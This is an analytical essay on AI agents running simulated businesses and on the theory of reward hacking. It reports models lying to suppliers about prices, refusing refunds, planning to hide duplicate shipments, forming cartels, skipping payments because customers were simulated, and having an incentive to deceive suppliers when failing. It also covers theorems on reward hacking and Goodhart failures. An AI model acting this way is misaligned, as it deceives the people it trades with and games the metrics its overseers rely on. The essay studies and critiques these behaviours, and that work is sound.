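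In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported on three new models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each ran the business alone six times, and the three then competed in four Arena games. None of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and rejected it each time.

| Model | Average solo balance | Average Arena balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
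| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text the model had at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

In one solo run, Opus 5.5 understated its previous distributor's prices by about 21% when it quoted them to a new supplier. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

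A lie of this kind can save a model far more money than refusing a refund. At a hypothetical ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each would add up to nearly $1,280 over a year, though an honest request might have won some of that discount. The example shows why a model might stop fixing prices but keep lying to suppliers in a solo run, where buying cheaply is one of the main ways to raise the score.

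GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to both rivals and suppliers, refused most refunds, and wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds. The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was therefore real but limited, and a developer who had checked only for cartels would have missed the remaining misconduct.

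### Lying and the solo ranking

Models can apparently reach a high balance without misconduct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the solo ranking with an average of $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied.

| Model | Average solo balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
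| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The three models that did not lie averaged $10,886, and the six that did averaged $10,723. Including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 would not change this comparison much, since one was mostly honest, the other was not, and both scored well below Opus 4.7. Models can reach a high final balance with or without misconduct.

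The comparison cannot show that lying has no effect on the score, because the models also differ in skill. Astra might have made even more by lying, and Opus 5.5 might have made less by telling the truth. A better test would run the same model with and without a check of its quotes against its records before each email goes out. Andon Labs does note that the best models get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers, neither of which requires a false quote.

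### Few runs and a single judge

Each solo average comes from five or six runs, and Andon Labs publishes a margin with each average on its leaderboard. The margin is $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7, so the $245 difference between them means very little. Astra leads Opus 5 by more than $4,300, which is larger than their two margins combined. It leads second-placed GPT-6 Sol by about $1,090, barely more than Astra's margin, so Astra, the honest model, may not be better than Sol, the dishonest one.

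The evidence on cartels is weaker. In a separate set of internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, but the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

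The mix of models matters in Arena, as it did in Lee's pricing experiments. Opus 4.8 joined cartels when Fable 5 invited it, and might have colluded less among rivals that never invited it. Opus 5.5 did not collude, but neither did the two models it played against. Its thirty or so rejections suggest that the restraint was its own, but four games with one set of rivals are not enough to show how it would respond to a rival that kept inviting it to collude.

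Models often realise they are in a simulation. In one case, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If that was the real reason, the same model might treat actual customers better. But awareness of the simulation can also improve behaviour. It led Opus 4.8 to think about what punishments the designers might have programmed. The tests therefore don't show whether a model would behave better or worse in a real business. A model could also mistake a real business for another test.

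Observer reports that the older Claude that ran the real vending machine at Anthropic lost money at first and let employees talk it into steep discounts. This is weak evidence of how a more capable model would behave, but it shows that a model running a shop can also fail by being too generous.

Models can report problems to a simulated management, which never acts on them. TechRepublic, citing TechCrunch, reports that every message received the same automated reply, saying that the report "may or may not be acted upon". Testing this channel shows a model that neither its own conduct nor its rivals' has consequences. The setup is a fair simulation of a badly supervised business, but the results reveal little about how the models would behave under a manager who read the complaints. TechRepublic also cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction against coercion reduced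 the most extreme behaviour in every model tested. This is more encouraging than the result from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who found that banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, though instructions may affect coercion and collusion differently.

Andon Labs designs the simulation, runs it, interprets the transcripts and chooses which examples to publish. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, takes the results in its *Vending-Bench 2* from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so it doesn't provide an independent check. The quoted emails and reasoning make individual incidents convincing, and Andon Labs reports good behaviour as well as bad, including results unflattering to its partner, Anthropic. The incident totals are harder to trust, because another reader might classify a rejected cartel or a broken truce differently.

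Other researchers have begun building comparable tests. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a coffee supply chain in which language models run different kinds of firm and trade with each other. To study misconduct under pressure, it gives two competing roasters the same revenue target and varies which model runs the rival. This tests how the mix of models affects behaviour more directly than a few Arena games between whichever models are new.

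### Real money and financial distress

Andon Labs has since launched a real-world competition, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models invent their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money, with 12 sales between them. One of them, a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made two sales and lost $503. These businesses were new, so the figures could improve, but a high balance in Vending-Bench does not guarantee profit from real customers.

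Averages like those above show little about how an agent behaves when its money is about to run out. At that point, a score based on the final balance can give the agent a different incentive. A position paper for NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, uses experiments to examine agent-run businesses in financial distress.

Suppose a business has an empty account in a simulation that, like CoffeeBench, allows purchases on credit. The agent can close the business and score 0, or it can obtain goods worth $300 by assuring a supplier that payment is certain. There is a one in five chance that the goods sell well enough for the business to pay the supplier and finish with $1,000. Otherwise, the business fails with nothing in the account and the supplier loses $300.

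The second choice has an average score of $200, so an agent that maximises only its balance will take it. The supplier's average loss is $240, more than the business can expect to gain. Because the account cannot fall below zero in this example, the agent's score includes all of the possible gain and none of the supplier's loss. With $5,000 in its account, the same agent would have to pay the $300 either way. Its average gain from the deal would be $200 minus $240, a loss of $40, so it would turn the deal down. An agent can therefore behave well throughout a profitable year and still have a reason to deceive a supplier once the business is failing, under the same instruction.

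## Agents trained on a score for market health: Agent Bazaar

Vending-Bench scores each model on its own bank balance, even when several models share a market. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) instead scored whole markets, then trained a model to do well on measures of market health. They call their goal economic alignment, meaning that agents keep markets stable and protect people from exploitation and fraud. They simulated one market where firms can undercut each other into bankruptcy, and another where a dishonest seller hides behind several identities.

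### Five firms and thirty customers a day

In the first market, five firms run by language models sell the same good for 365 days. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit for its stock. Every day it sees its own recent results and some of its rivals' prices, then sets a price and decides how much to buy. About 30 customers arrive each day, look at the prices of a few firms chosen at random, and buy from the cheapest. A firm's reward is its profit:

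price × units sold − 1 × units bought − 2 − 0.05 × cash.

The 2 is a daily overhead and the last term is a tax on cash. A firm whose cash falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves permanently.

If the firms share the customers equally, each sells 6 units a day and needs a price of about $1.33 to cover its stock and overhead. The tax shrinks as the firm's cash does, so it mainly limits how large a reserve the firm can keep. At a price of $2.00, a firm earns $4 a day after paying for stock and overhead. Its cash falls from $500 and settles near $80, where the tax also takes $4 a day.

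The untrained models read about the market in a prompt, as in Vending-Bench, and never learned from this reward. The table shows results from three runs per model, in which each customer compared three firms.

| Model running all five firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

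Firms run by Gemini undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivor then raised its price. Those run by GPT followed a similar pattern. Those run by Sonnet settled on a workable price without any special instructions.

It is hard to tell whether the price war was a mistake. A lone survivor that charged $3.42 and served all 30 customers would earn about $71 a day before tax. Only 2 of the 15 Gemini firms survived, but a 2 in 15 chance of earning $71 is still worth about $9 a day, compared with the $3.64 a firm earns at Sonnet's price. A patient firm might therefore accept a price war if its losses along the way were small enough. The models may also have just priced badly.

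Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, recommend checking whether simulated sellers pursue profit at all before drawing conclusions about markets. In their simulated hotel negotiations, a seller told to push harder for profit earned 33.8 on average, compared with 57.5 under ordinary instructions. The result supports making this check, but six conversations per prompt are too few to show how sellers behave in general.

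### More prices, more bankruptcies

Karten and colleagues then added instructions to some firms' prompts. These "Stabilizing Firms" were told that they were price anchors, that they must never sell below cost including overhead, and that they should hold their price when rivals cut theirs. When each customer saw a single price, making three of the five firms stabilising cut the bankruptcy rate to between 13 and 20 per cent for all three models. When customers compared three prices, the rate for Gemini fell to 7 per cent only when all five firms were stabilising. When customers compared all five prices, more than 65 per cent of firms failed under every model, even when all five had the instructions.

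In a Princeton senior thesis also titled *Agent Bazaar*, Crow (2026) calls the effect of greater price visibility counterintuitive. Counting the customers makes it less surprising. If all five prices differ and the cheaper firms have enough stock, average daily sales are as follows.

| Firm | Customers see 1 price | Customers see 3 | Customers see 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 0 |
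| Third | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Undercutting gains a firm no customers when they see only one price, but when they see five, a one-cent difference sends them all to the cheapest firm. The other four sell nothing, and a firm that neither buys nor sells uses up its $500 in 51 days. Most firms can therefore fail in this setting even if none sells below cost. The bankruptcy rate in this setting partly reflects the assumption that customers choose only on price.

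The same arithmetic shows how a stabilising firm can lose customers by following its instructions. If two ordinary firms undercut three stabilising ones and customers compare three prices, the two cheaper firms take 27 of the 30 customers. Karten and colleagues write that stabilising firms reduced bankruptcies across all models. But in this setting GPT's bankruptcy rate was above 80 per cent with three stabilising firms and 67 per cent with none, though with three runs each the difference could be due to chance.

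### Used cars and fake identities

The second market has twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars, who trade over 50 steps. Only the seller knows whether a car is poor, fair, good or mint. Buyers see a written description, a price and, in the main results, the seller's reputation, which is the share of positive votes among its last ten. A buyer's gain is

quality × $50,000 − price,

where quality runs from 0.1 for a poor car to 1 for a mint one. Someone who pays $30,000 for a poor car described as good loses $25,000.

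One dishonest seller controls three, six or nine of the twelve identities and sells only poor cars under flattering descriptions. When an identity's reputation drops below 0.3, the seller abandons it and opens a new one with a reputation of 0.8. This use of many false identities is called a Sybil attack. Because the seller is dishonest by design, the market tests whether buyers can spot fraud, not whether sellers learn it from a profit reward.

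With three fake identities, the dishonest seller took less than 5 per cent of revenue. With nine, its share was between 10 and 17 per cent, although it then ran three quarters of the stalls. Buyers protected themselves partly by buying less, and bids fell from about ten per step to six. A prompt called the Skeptical Guardian instructed buyers to check the price against the claimed quality and the seller's reputation. With six fake identities and Gemini as the buyer, the prompt cut the dishonest seller's share of revenue by about 30 per cent. Buyers went from a large average loss to nearly breaking even.

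### Four terms and two training rewards

Karten and colleagues combine the results of both markets in the Economic Alignment Score, or EAS:

Agent Bazaar trains agents on EAS, a market health score that is the average of four terms: (1 − bankruptcy rate) × (1 − price volatility), detection rate × (1 − deceptive purchase rate), market survival rate, and agents' profit.

Agent Bazaar calls the four terms stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. It divides each term by the best result any tested agent achieved, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

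They then trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model with 9 billion weights. The training method, REINFORCE++, makes a model's actions more probable when they belong to episodes that scored well. For the used-car buyer, the reward was

0.4 × detection rate + 0.3 × buyers' gain (scaled) + 0.3 × market health.

Karten and colleagues do not write out the reward for the price-war market. They say they scored the training episodes with the EAS, and they report progress using its stability term, so the reward was probably close to that term, perhaps with profit added.

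Karten and colleagues had to fix the part of the training objective meant to stop the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. This part subtracts a penalty based on the logarithm of an action's new probability divided by its old one. If training halves the probability, the logarithm is −0.69, so with a weight of 0.2 the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.14 for drifting. They found that such bonuses made training collapse, and squared the logarithm so that any change in probability incurs a penalty.

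Agent Bazaar also adjusted the difficulty as training went on. In the price-war market, all five firms were stabilising at first, and ordinary competitors joined as survival improved. In the used-car market, the number of fake identities grew from three to about seven.

### From 0.47 to 0.79

The trained model, which they named AI Bazaar, scored highest of the 20 they compared. The table gives the scores they discuss.

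| Model | EAS |
|---|---|
| AI Bazaar (trained Qwen 3.5 9B) | 0.79 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B before training | 0.47 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.28 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.18 |

The numbers in the open models' names give their size in billions of weights, and size doesn't predict the score. Nearly all of the trained model's improvement seems to come from the price-war market. Its detection of fake identities rose only from 88 to 92 per cent, and it bought from them 11 per cent of the time. If it performed the same way in the final tests, the rise in detection would account for about 0.01 of the EAS before scaling.

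In the price-war market, overall survival rose from 21 to 87 per cent during training, and prices settled near $2.00. Untrained rivals survived 68 per cent of the time, up from 0. Karten and colleagues regard this as the key result, because the trained firms kept their competitors in business as well as themselves.

The starting figure of 0 is puzzling. Under the schedule in Agent Bazaar, all five firms were stabilising whenever survival was below 60 per cent, so there should have been no ordinary rivals when training began. The 0 may come from a separate test, but the paper doesn't describe one. Agent Bazaar also reports that the model kept markets stable when competitors outnumbered it, but the stage it cites had at least three stabilising firms out of five.

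The training episodes were also short, at 32 steps each. With the starting cash and charges used in the year-long tests, a firm that did nothing would still have about $65 after 32 steps. Firms that failed by then must have sold at a loss or bought stock they could not sell. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more careful buying, which the stabilising prompt also recommends, rather than from a steadier price.

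### Checking the score

The welfare term is the market survival rate. The formula doesn't include what buyers gain (consumer surplus), although this was part of the reward in the used-car market. However, *Open Agent Bazaar*, a reimplementation of the simulation by the software company Swarms, describes the welfare term as covering both survival and consumer surplus, as most readers would expect from the name.

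Survival also overlaps with the first term. If it means the share of firms still in business, it equals 1 minus the bankruptcy rate. In that case, when one firm in five fails in a market with steady prices, the EAS falls by 0.05 through stability and another 0.05 through welfare, not counting any effect on profit.

Because scores are scaled by the best agent, adding a model can reverse the ranking of two others whose results haven't changed. Suppose model A has a stability of 0.9 and a profit of 20, model B has 0.6 and 40, and the two are equal on everything else. Scaled by the better of the two, A's terms are 1 and 0.5 and B's are 0.67 and 1, so B is ahead. If a third model with poor stability then earns a profit of 100, A's terms become 1 and 0.2 and B's become 0.67 and 0.4, which puts A ahead. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that new models can shift existing scores and say this is by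 design.

The winning model had also been trained on much of what the score measures. Its reward included the detection rate and probably the stability term, while the other models had no such training. Its first place shows that training can raise these quantities, which the prompts alone had not done in the harder markets, but it does not show whether buyers were better off.

### Two markets that differ only in price

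Two hypothetical markets, which Karten and colleagues did not run, show how their EAS formula treats buyers. In each market, 30 customers a day each buy one unit that is worth $4 to them. Five firms pay $1 per unit and $2 each in overhead, none goes bankrupt, and prices never change. The integrity term is 0.81 in both markets. The most profitable agent in the comparison earns $50 a day before the tax on cash.

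| | Price of $1.50 | Price of $3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' gain per day | $75 | $30 |
| Firms' profit per day | $5 | $50 |
| Total gain per day | $80 | $80 |
| Stability | 1 | 1 |
| Integrity | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Welfare (survival) | 1 | 1 |
| Profitability | 0.1 | 1 |
| **EAS** | **0.73** | **0.95** |

Doubling the price moves $45 a day from customers to firms and produces nothing, yet the score rises by more than 0.2. Under Calvano and colleagues' profit gain measure, the same rise in profit would be a warning sign.

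Replacing survival with buyers' gain would not fix this. Buyers' gain, divided by its highest value of $75, is 1 at the lower price and 0.4 at the higher one. The scores become 0.73 and 0.80, so the expensive market still scores higher. This happens because the scaling counts a dollar of profit as 1/50 of a point and a dollar of buyers' gain as 1/75. If a single term for the total gain replaced both welfare and profitability, the two markets would tie. To make the cheaper market score higher, a designer would have to give buyers' gain extra weight.

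A score based only on buyers' gain would also be incomplete, because it would leave out sellers' losses. Zhu and Chang tested two marketplace rules for hotel bookings, one against asking about a customer's budget and one against forcing optional extras into the basic offer. With a seller programmed to maximise profit, the rules gained buyers 44.0 but lost the seller 68.5, so the total fell by 24.5. With a seller programmed to force unwanted extras, buyers again gained 44.0, but the seller lost only 25.3, so the total rose by 18.7. Zhu and Chang therefore want studies to report buyers' gain, sellers' profit and the total together. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), on AI agents that buy for people, similarly recommends reporting the separate outcomes alongside any overall score, so that readers can apply other weights.

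### The case for a floor above cost

There is a sound argument for a price floor. Shops cannot sell below cost indefinitely, and in Gemini's markets the customers who had benefited from the price war ended up paying $3.42, far more than they pay at $2.00. Firms also need some margin for bad days. At $1.50, with customers split equally, a firm's cash would settle around $20, which one badly judged stock order could wipe out.

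Still, $2.00 is 67 cents more than the $1.33 that would cover five firms' costs, which adds up to about $20 a day across 30 customers. And five firms may be more than this market needs. One firm serving everybody could cover its costs at $1.07, and two could do it at $1.13. Some bankruptcies would therefore save buyers money, provided that enough firms stayed open to keep one another from raising prices, but the EAS counts every bankruptcy as harm.

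The stabilising prompt has two rules. The first, not to sell below cost including overhead, is ordinary prudence. The second, to hold a higher target price while rivals charge less, is closer to what competition authorities worry about. It isn't collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, because the firm holds its price whatever its rivals do and doesn't punish them. But if every shop on a platform used the same trained model, customers would have no cheaper rival to turn to, and the price would depend on the outcome of a single training run.

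*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes similar behaviour as a way for sellers to earn more. When language models competed against simple undercutting programs, they set high prices and the programs followed them upwards. When language models competed with each other, prices ranged from near-monopoly to competitive levels. Prices were competitive where sellers could see rivals' prices and had only summaries of past ones, which seemed to make high prices harder to coordinate. A designer who hid prices to prevent bankruptcies might therefore make high prices easier to coordinate.

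Karten and colleagues acknowledge that all goods in their simulation are identical, demand on one day is unrelated to demand on the next, and there are no order books. They think real markets would probably make the failures worse. Another limit is that the trained model faced a fixed copy of the untrained one, so nobody knows how it would cope with rivals that learn to exploit a firm that never cuts its price.

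### Rules evolved for a stability score

A study from February 2026 used a similar kind of score to select written rules, without changing any model's weights. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, placed six language-model agents on a small grid, in two teams that gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least. A shared list of rules, called a constitution, guides the agents. The language model that plays the agents is also used to rewrite the rules repeatedly, and the search keeps those with the highest stability score:

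0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict, or 0 if this is negative.

Productivity is the completed share of the projects, survival is the share of agents left at the end, and conflict counts attacks and thefts.

| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
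| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules begin with an order to deposit needed materials immediately. Under these rules, messages and other social actions made up about 1 per cent of all actions, down from 62 per cent under the "helpful, harmless and honest" rules. The improvement in coordination was real, and anyone can read the rules and see why they work.

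The overseer always removes four of the six agents, so no constitution can save more than two. Survival, which Kumar and colleagues present as a concern for the worst-off, therefore adds the same 0.1 to three of the four scores and caps the total at 0.6. The evolved rules' entire advantage over "helpful, harmless and honest" comes from productivity. Kumar and colleagues also checked 27 combinations of weights, and the evolved rules always beat "helpful, harmless and honest", which always beat sabotage. This ranking was guaranteed, because the winner of each comparison is at least as good on all three components. Changing the weights could have changed the ranking only if one constitution had been better than another on one component and worse on a different one.

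A follow-up, *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), applied the same score to a game in which each player receives 10 tokens a round and can put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally. The evolved rules were to contribute all 10 tokens and to pay to punish anyone who didn't. These rules scored 0.470, compared with 0.380 for rules the agents debated and voted on themselves.

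The researchers then kept the evolved rules but made the pool shrink by a quarter. A player who contributed 10 tokens along with everyone else now got back 7.5 instead of 15. The evolved rules' score rose slightly to 0.477, but they came last, because agents without a constitution now scored 0.513 and those with debated rules 0.536. Agents that wrote their own rules could see that the pool was shrinking. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting from evolved rules and letting the agents amend them when conditions change.

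## What the cases share: why the metric and the goal come apart

The evolved rules in the token game ranked last once the shared pool began to shrink, because the search had selected them while the pool was growing. In the seven main cases, the reward and the intended goal diverged in several other ways.

| Case | Reward | Intended goal | What the reward left out | What emerged | After a change of reward |
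|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar with seven nights (Wolpert and colleagues) | A share of one's own night's reward | The highest total enjoyment | Crowding for the other visitors | Every night equally overcrowded | The difference reward produced the highest possible total, with 132 of 168 agents on one packed night |
| Tax planner (Zheng and colleagues) | Equality × total coins | A good balance of equality and output | Effort, and any weight on the richest worker's coins | Highest rates on middle incomes; high earners moved income between years | Rewarding a weighted average of utilities led to higher overall rates with ten workers |
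| Pricing programs (Calvano and colleagues) | The firm's own profit | For a regulator, a market that serves buyers | What buyers lose | High prices, kept up by punishing price cuts | Less weight on future profit cut the profit gain from 85 to 16 per cent |
| Trading agent (Byrd) | Profit on each sale | Profit from honest trading | Losses of misled traders | Spoofing | A penalty for orders that resemble spoofing cut those losses by almost 90 per cent |
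| Persuasive writer (El and Zou) | Being chosen over a rival message | Persuasion that stays faithful to the source | Accuracy | More unsupported claims in most runs | In a similar experiment by Wei and colleagues, a penalty cut misaligned tactics by more than half |
| Vending business (Andon Labs) | Final bank balance, as a goal in the prompt | A well-run business | Treatment of customers, suppliers and rivals | Cartels, false quotes and refused refunds in many models | Not tested |
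| Agent Bazaar (Karten and colleagues) | Measures of market health | Stable markets that protect people | What buyers pay in the price-war market | Fewer bankruptcies, with prices near $2.00 | Not tested |

In five of the seven cases, the reward left out harm that the agent did to others. In the other two, the tax planner and Agent Bazaar, the designers tried to count everyone, and the problem was how the formula weighted them. Changing the reward worked best in the bar case, where the designer could calculate exactly how much each visitor harmed the others. Byrd had to infer the harm from the pattern of an agent's orders, and the improvement was only partial.

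### Types of Goodhart failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal. In a follow-up post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, Manheim restates them with examples from basketball.

In regressional failure, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores partly selects for luck. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person would probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter. This failure affects designers who compare agents more than the agents themselves. If skill and luck account for equal shares of the variation in Vending-Bench scores across models, and a model finishes $2,000 above the average, skill probably explains only about $1,000 of that lead.

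In causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but someone improves the measure without advancing the goal. Tall people tend to be good at basketball, but practising basketball won't make anyone taller. Similarly, describing a watch case as silicone may sell it without improving the case, and an agent might lower its score from Byrd's spoofing recogniser without trading more honestly.

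Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds over ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The same kind of failure occurred with the seller rewarded for units sold, who ended up giving the goods away, and with the profit gain measure, which stopped measuring collusion when four GPT sellers set prices above the monopoly level.

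Adversarial failure happens because relying on a measure gives other people a reason to manipulate it. Buyers in Agent Bazaar used reputation to judge honesty, so the dishonest car seller created a new identity whenever an old one's reputation fell too low.

Four of the cases fit this scheme badly. Firms whose pricing programs learned to collude received the profit they wanted, so their metric matched their goal. In the bar problem, the agents' payoffs added up exactly to the total before and after training, but each agent ignored its effect on the others. Goodhart's law describes a relationship that held and then broke, but the weights in the tax planner's reward and in Agent Bazaar's score were questionable before any optimisation began, so those formulas may have misstated the goal from the start.

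Manheim's post adds five failures that involve at least two agents, and presents the list as tentative:

- Accidental steering means that one agent changes the system in a way another did not anticipate. The Saez tax formula, for example, assumes that one worker's response to a tax leaves other workers' incomes alone, which was false in the grid world.
- Coordination failure means that agents clash although their goals are compatible, as when firms run by Gemini undercut each other into bankruptcy.
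- Adversarial misalignment means that an agent exploits situations its victim's model of the world handles badly. Byrd's spoofer did this to traders who took its orders for real demand.
- Input spoofing and filtering means feeding a victim false or selective evidence to learn from, such as fake reviews.
- Goal co-option means altering another agent's reward or exploiting a quirk in it. None of the seven cases is a clear example, though players who voted strategically to influence a planner's training would come close.

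The price-fixing cartel in Vending-Bench does not obviously belong on this list, because the sellers coordinated successfully and the people harmed were customers outside the agreement.

### Proxies that cannot mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy score can never lower the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if some strategy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

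Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is safe, even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that rewards 1 for each is also safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, this proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

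The main theorem is that if the agent may choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy that can never mislead must either rank all strategies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The only exception is when every strategy earns the same true reward. The theorem holds because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and two sums with differently proportioned weights disagree about some possible change. For example, if the goal is x + y and the proxy is x + 2y, giving up 3 units of x for 2 units of y raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the goal by 1.

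Considering only strategies that score well on the proxy does not remove the problem. Limiting the agent to a finite list of strategies can, because the list may not include the change on which the two sums disagree. The theorem assumes a single agent and finite numbers of situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training never reaches the strategies for which the proxy is misleading.

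### Omitted goods and limited resources

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) explains why an omission from the reward can do so much damage. Suppose a goal depends on several goods that draw on the same limited resources, but the reward includes only some of them. An agent that maximises this reward will reduce every omitted good to its lowest possible level, because each reduction frees resources for goods that raise its score.

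A numerical example comes from Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The goal is x + y, neither good can fall below 0, and the affordable combinations satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each additional unit of a good therefore costs twice as much as the one before. The best choice is about 3.32 units of each good, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose the reward counts only x and the agent starts with 3 units of each. It might take the following path.

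| x (rewarded) | y (omitted) | Goal, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the agent uses spare resources, and the goal improves. After that it has to give up y to gain x, and each unit of y yields less x than the one before. The last unit yields only 0.08 of x, but the reward still rises, so the agent gives it up.

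The argument depends on the goods competing for resources. In the economy of Evans and colleagues, wealth became more equal although the government received no reward for equality. Equality can rise without using up resources that the rewarded goods require, so the theorem does not imply that it will fall. In Vending-Bench, by contrast, every refund reduces the balance, and Opus 5 paid almost none.

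### A rise followed by a fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use geometry to explain why training on a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it. They treat each strategy as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible strategies form a solid shape with flat sides, and a reward corresponds to a direction through it. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the point reaches a side of the shape, it can only move along that side, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

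A simplified example is a workshop that has 10 hours to make two products, x and y. Each unit of x takes two hours and each unit of y takes one, so 2x + y cannot exceed 10. The goal is x + y, but the reward is 3x + y. Starting from one unit of each, the fastest way to raise the reward is to add three units of x for every unit of y. This uses all 10 hours once the workshop makes 4 units of x and 2 of y. By then the goal has risen from 2 to 6 and the reward from 4 to 14. The only way to increase the reward further is to give up 2 units of y for 1 more of x, which raises the reward to 15 but lowers the goal to 5.

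Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern by testing many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of situations. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, and the fall was milder for agents that gave little weight to the future. Calvano and colleagues found that impatient agents also produced better results for buyers, but for a different reason. An impatient firm has little to fear from later punishment.

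The same paper proposes a rule for stopping early. The designer estimates the largest plausible angle between the two rewards and stops training when the proxy's gain, per unit of distance moved, falls below

sin(angle) × length of the proxy's direction.

In the workshop, the angle is about 27 degrees and the threshold is 1.41. The gain per unit of distance starts at 3.16 and drops to 0.45, below the threshold, when the hours run out. Training therefore stops at x = 4 and y = 2, just before the goal starts to fall.

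The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It gives up reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the chosen angle might decrease. If the workshop's actual goal were 5x + 2y, for example, continuing would have raised it from 24 to 25. The rule also does not protect a designer who underestimates the angle.

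### Enough capability, but not too much

A more recent theorem concerns how capable the agent should be. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a proxy that depends only on outcomes and stays fixed while the agent learns about its environment. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will do great harm unless this proxy contains an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. An agent that knows nothing does little harm, as when a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over.

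They call the result in between Goldilocks' Law. The agent chooses its behaviour to maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the best uninformed behaviour,

where λ sets the strength of optimisation and the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. However little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better on average than any uninformed strategy. The theorem assumes finite numbers of strategies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed strategies may turn out better than others.

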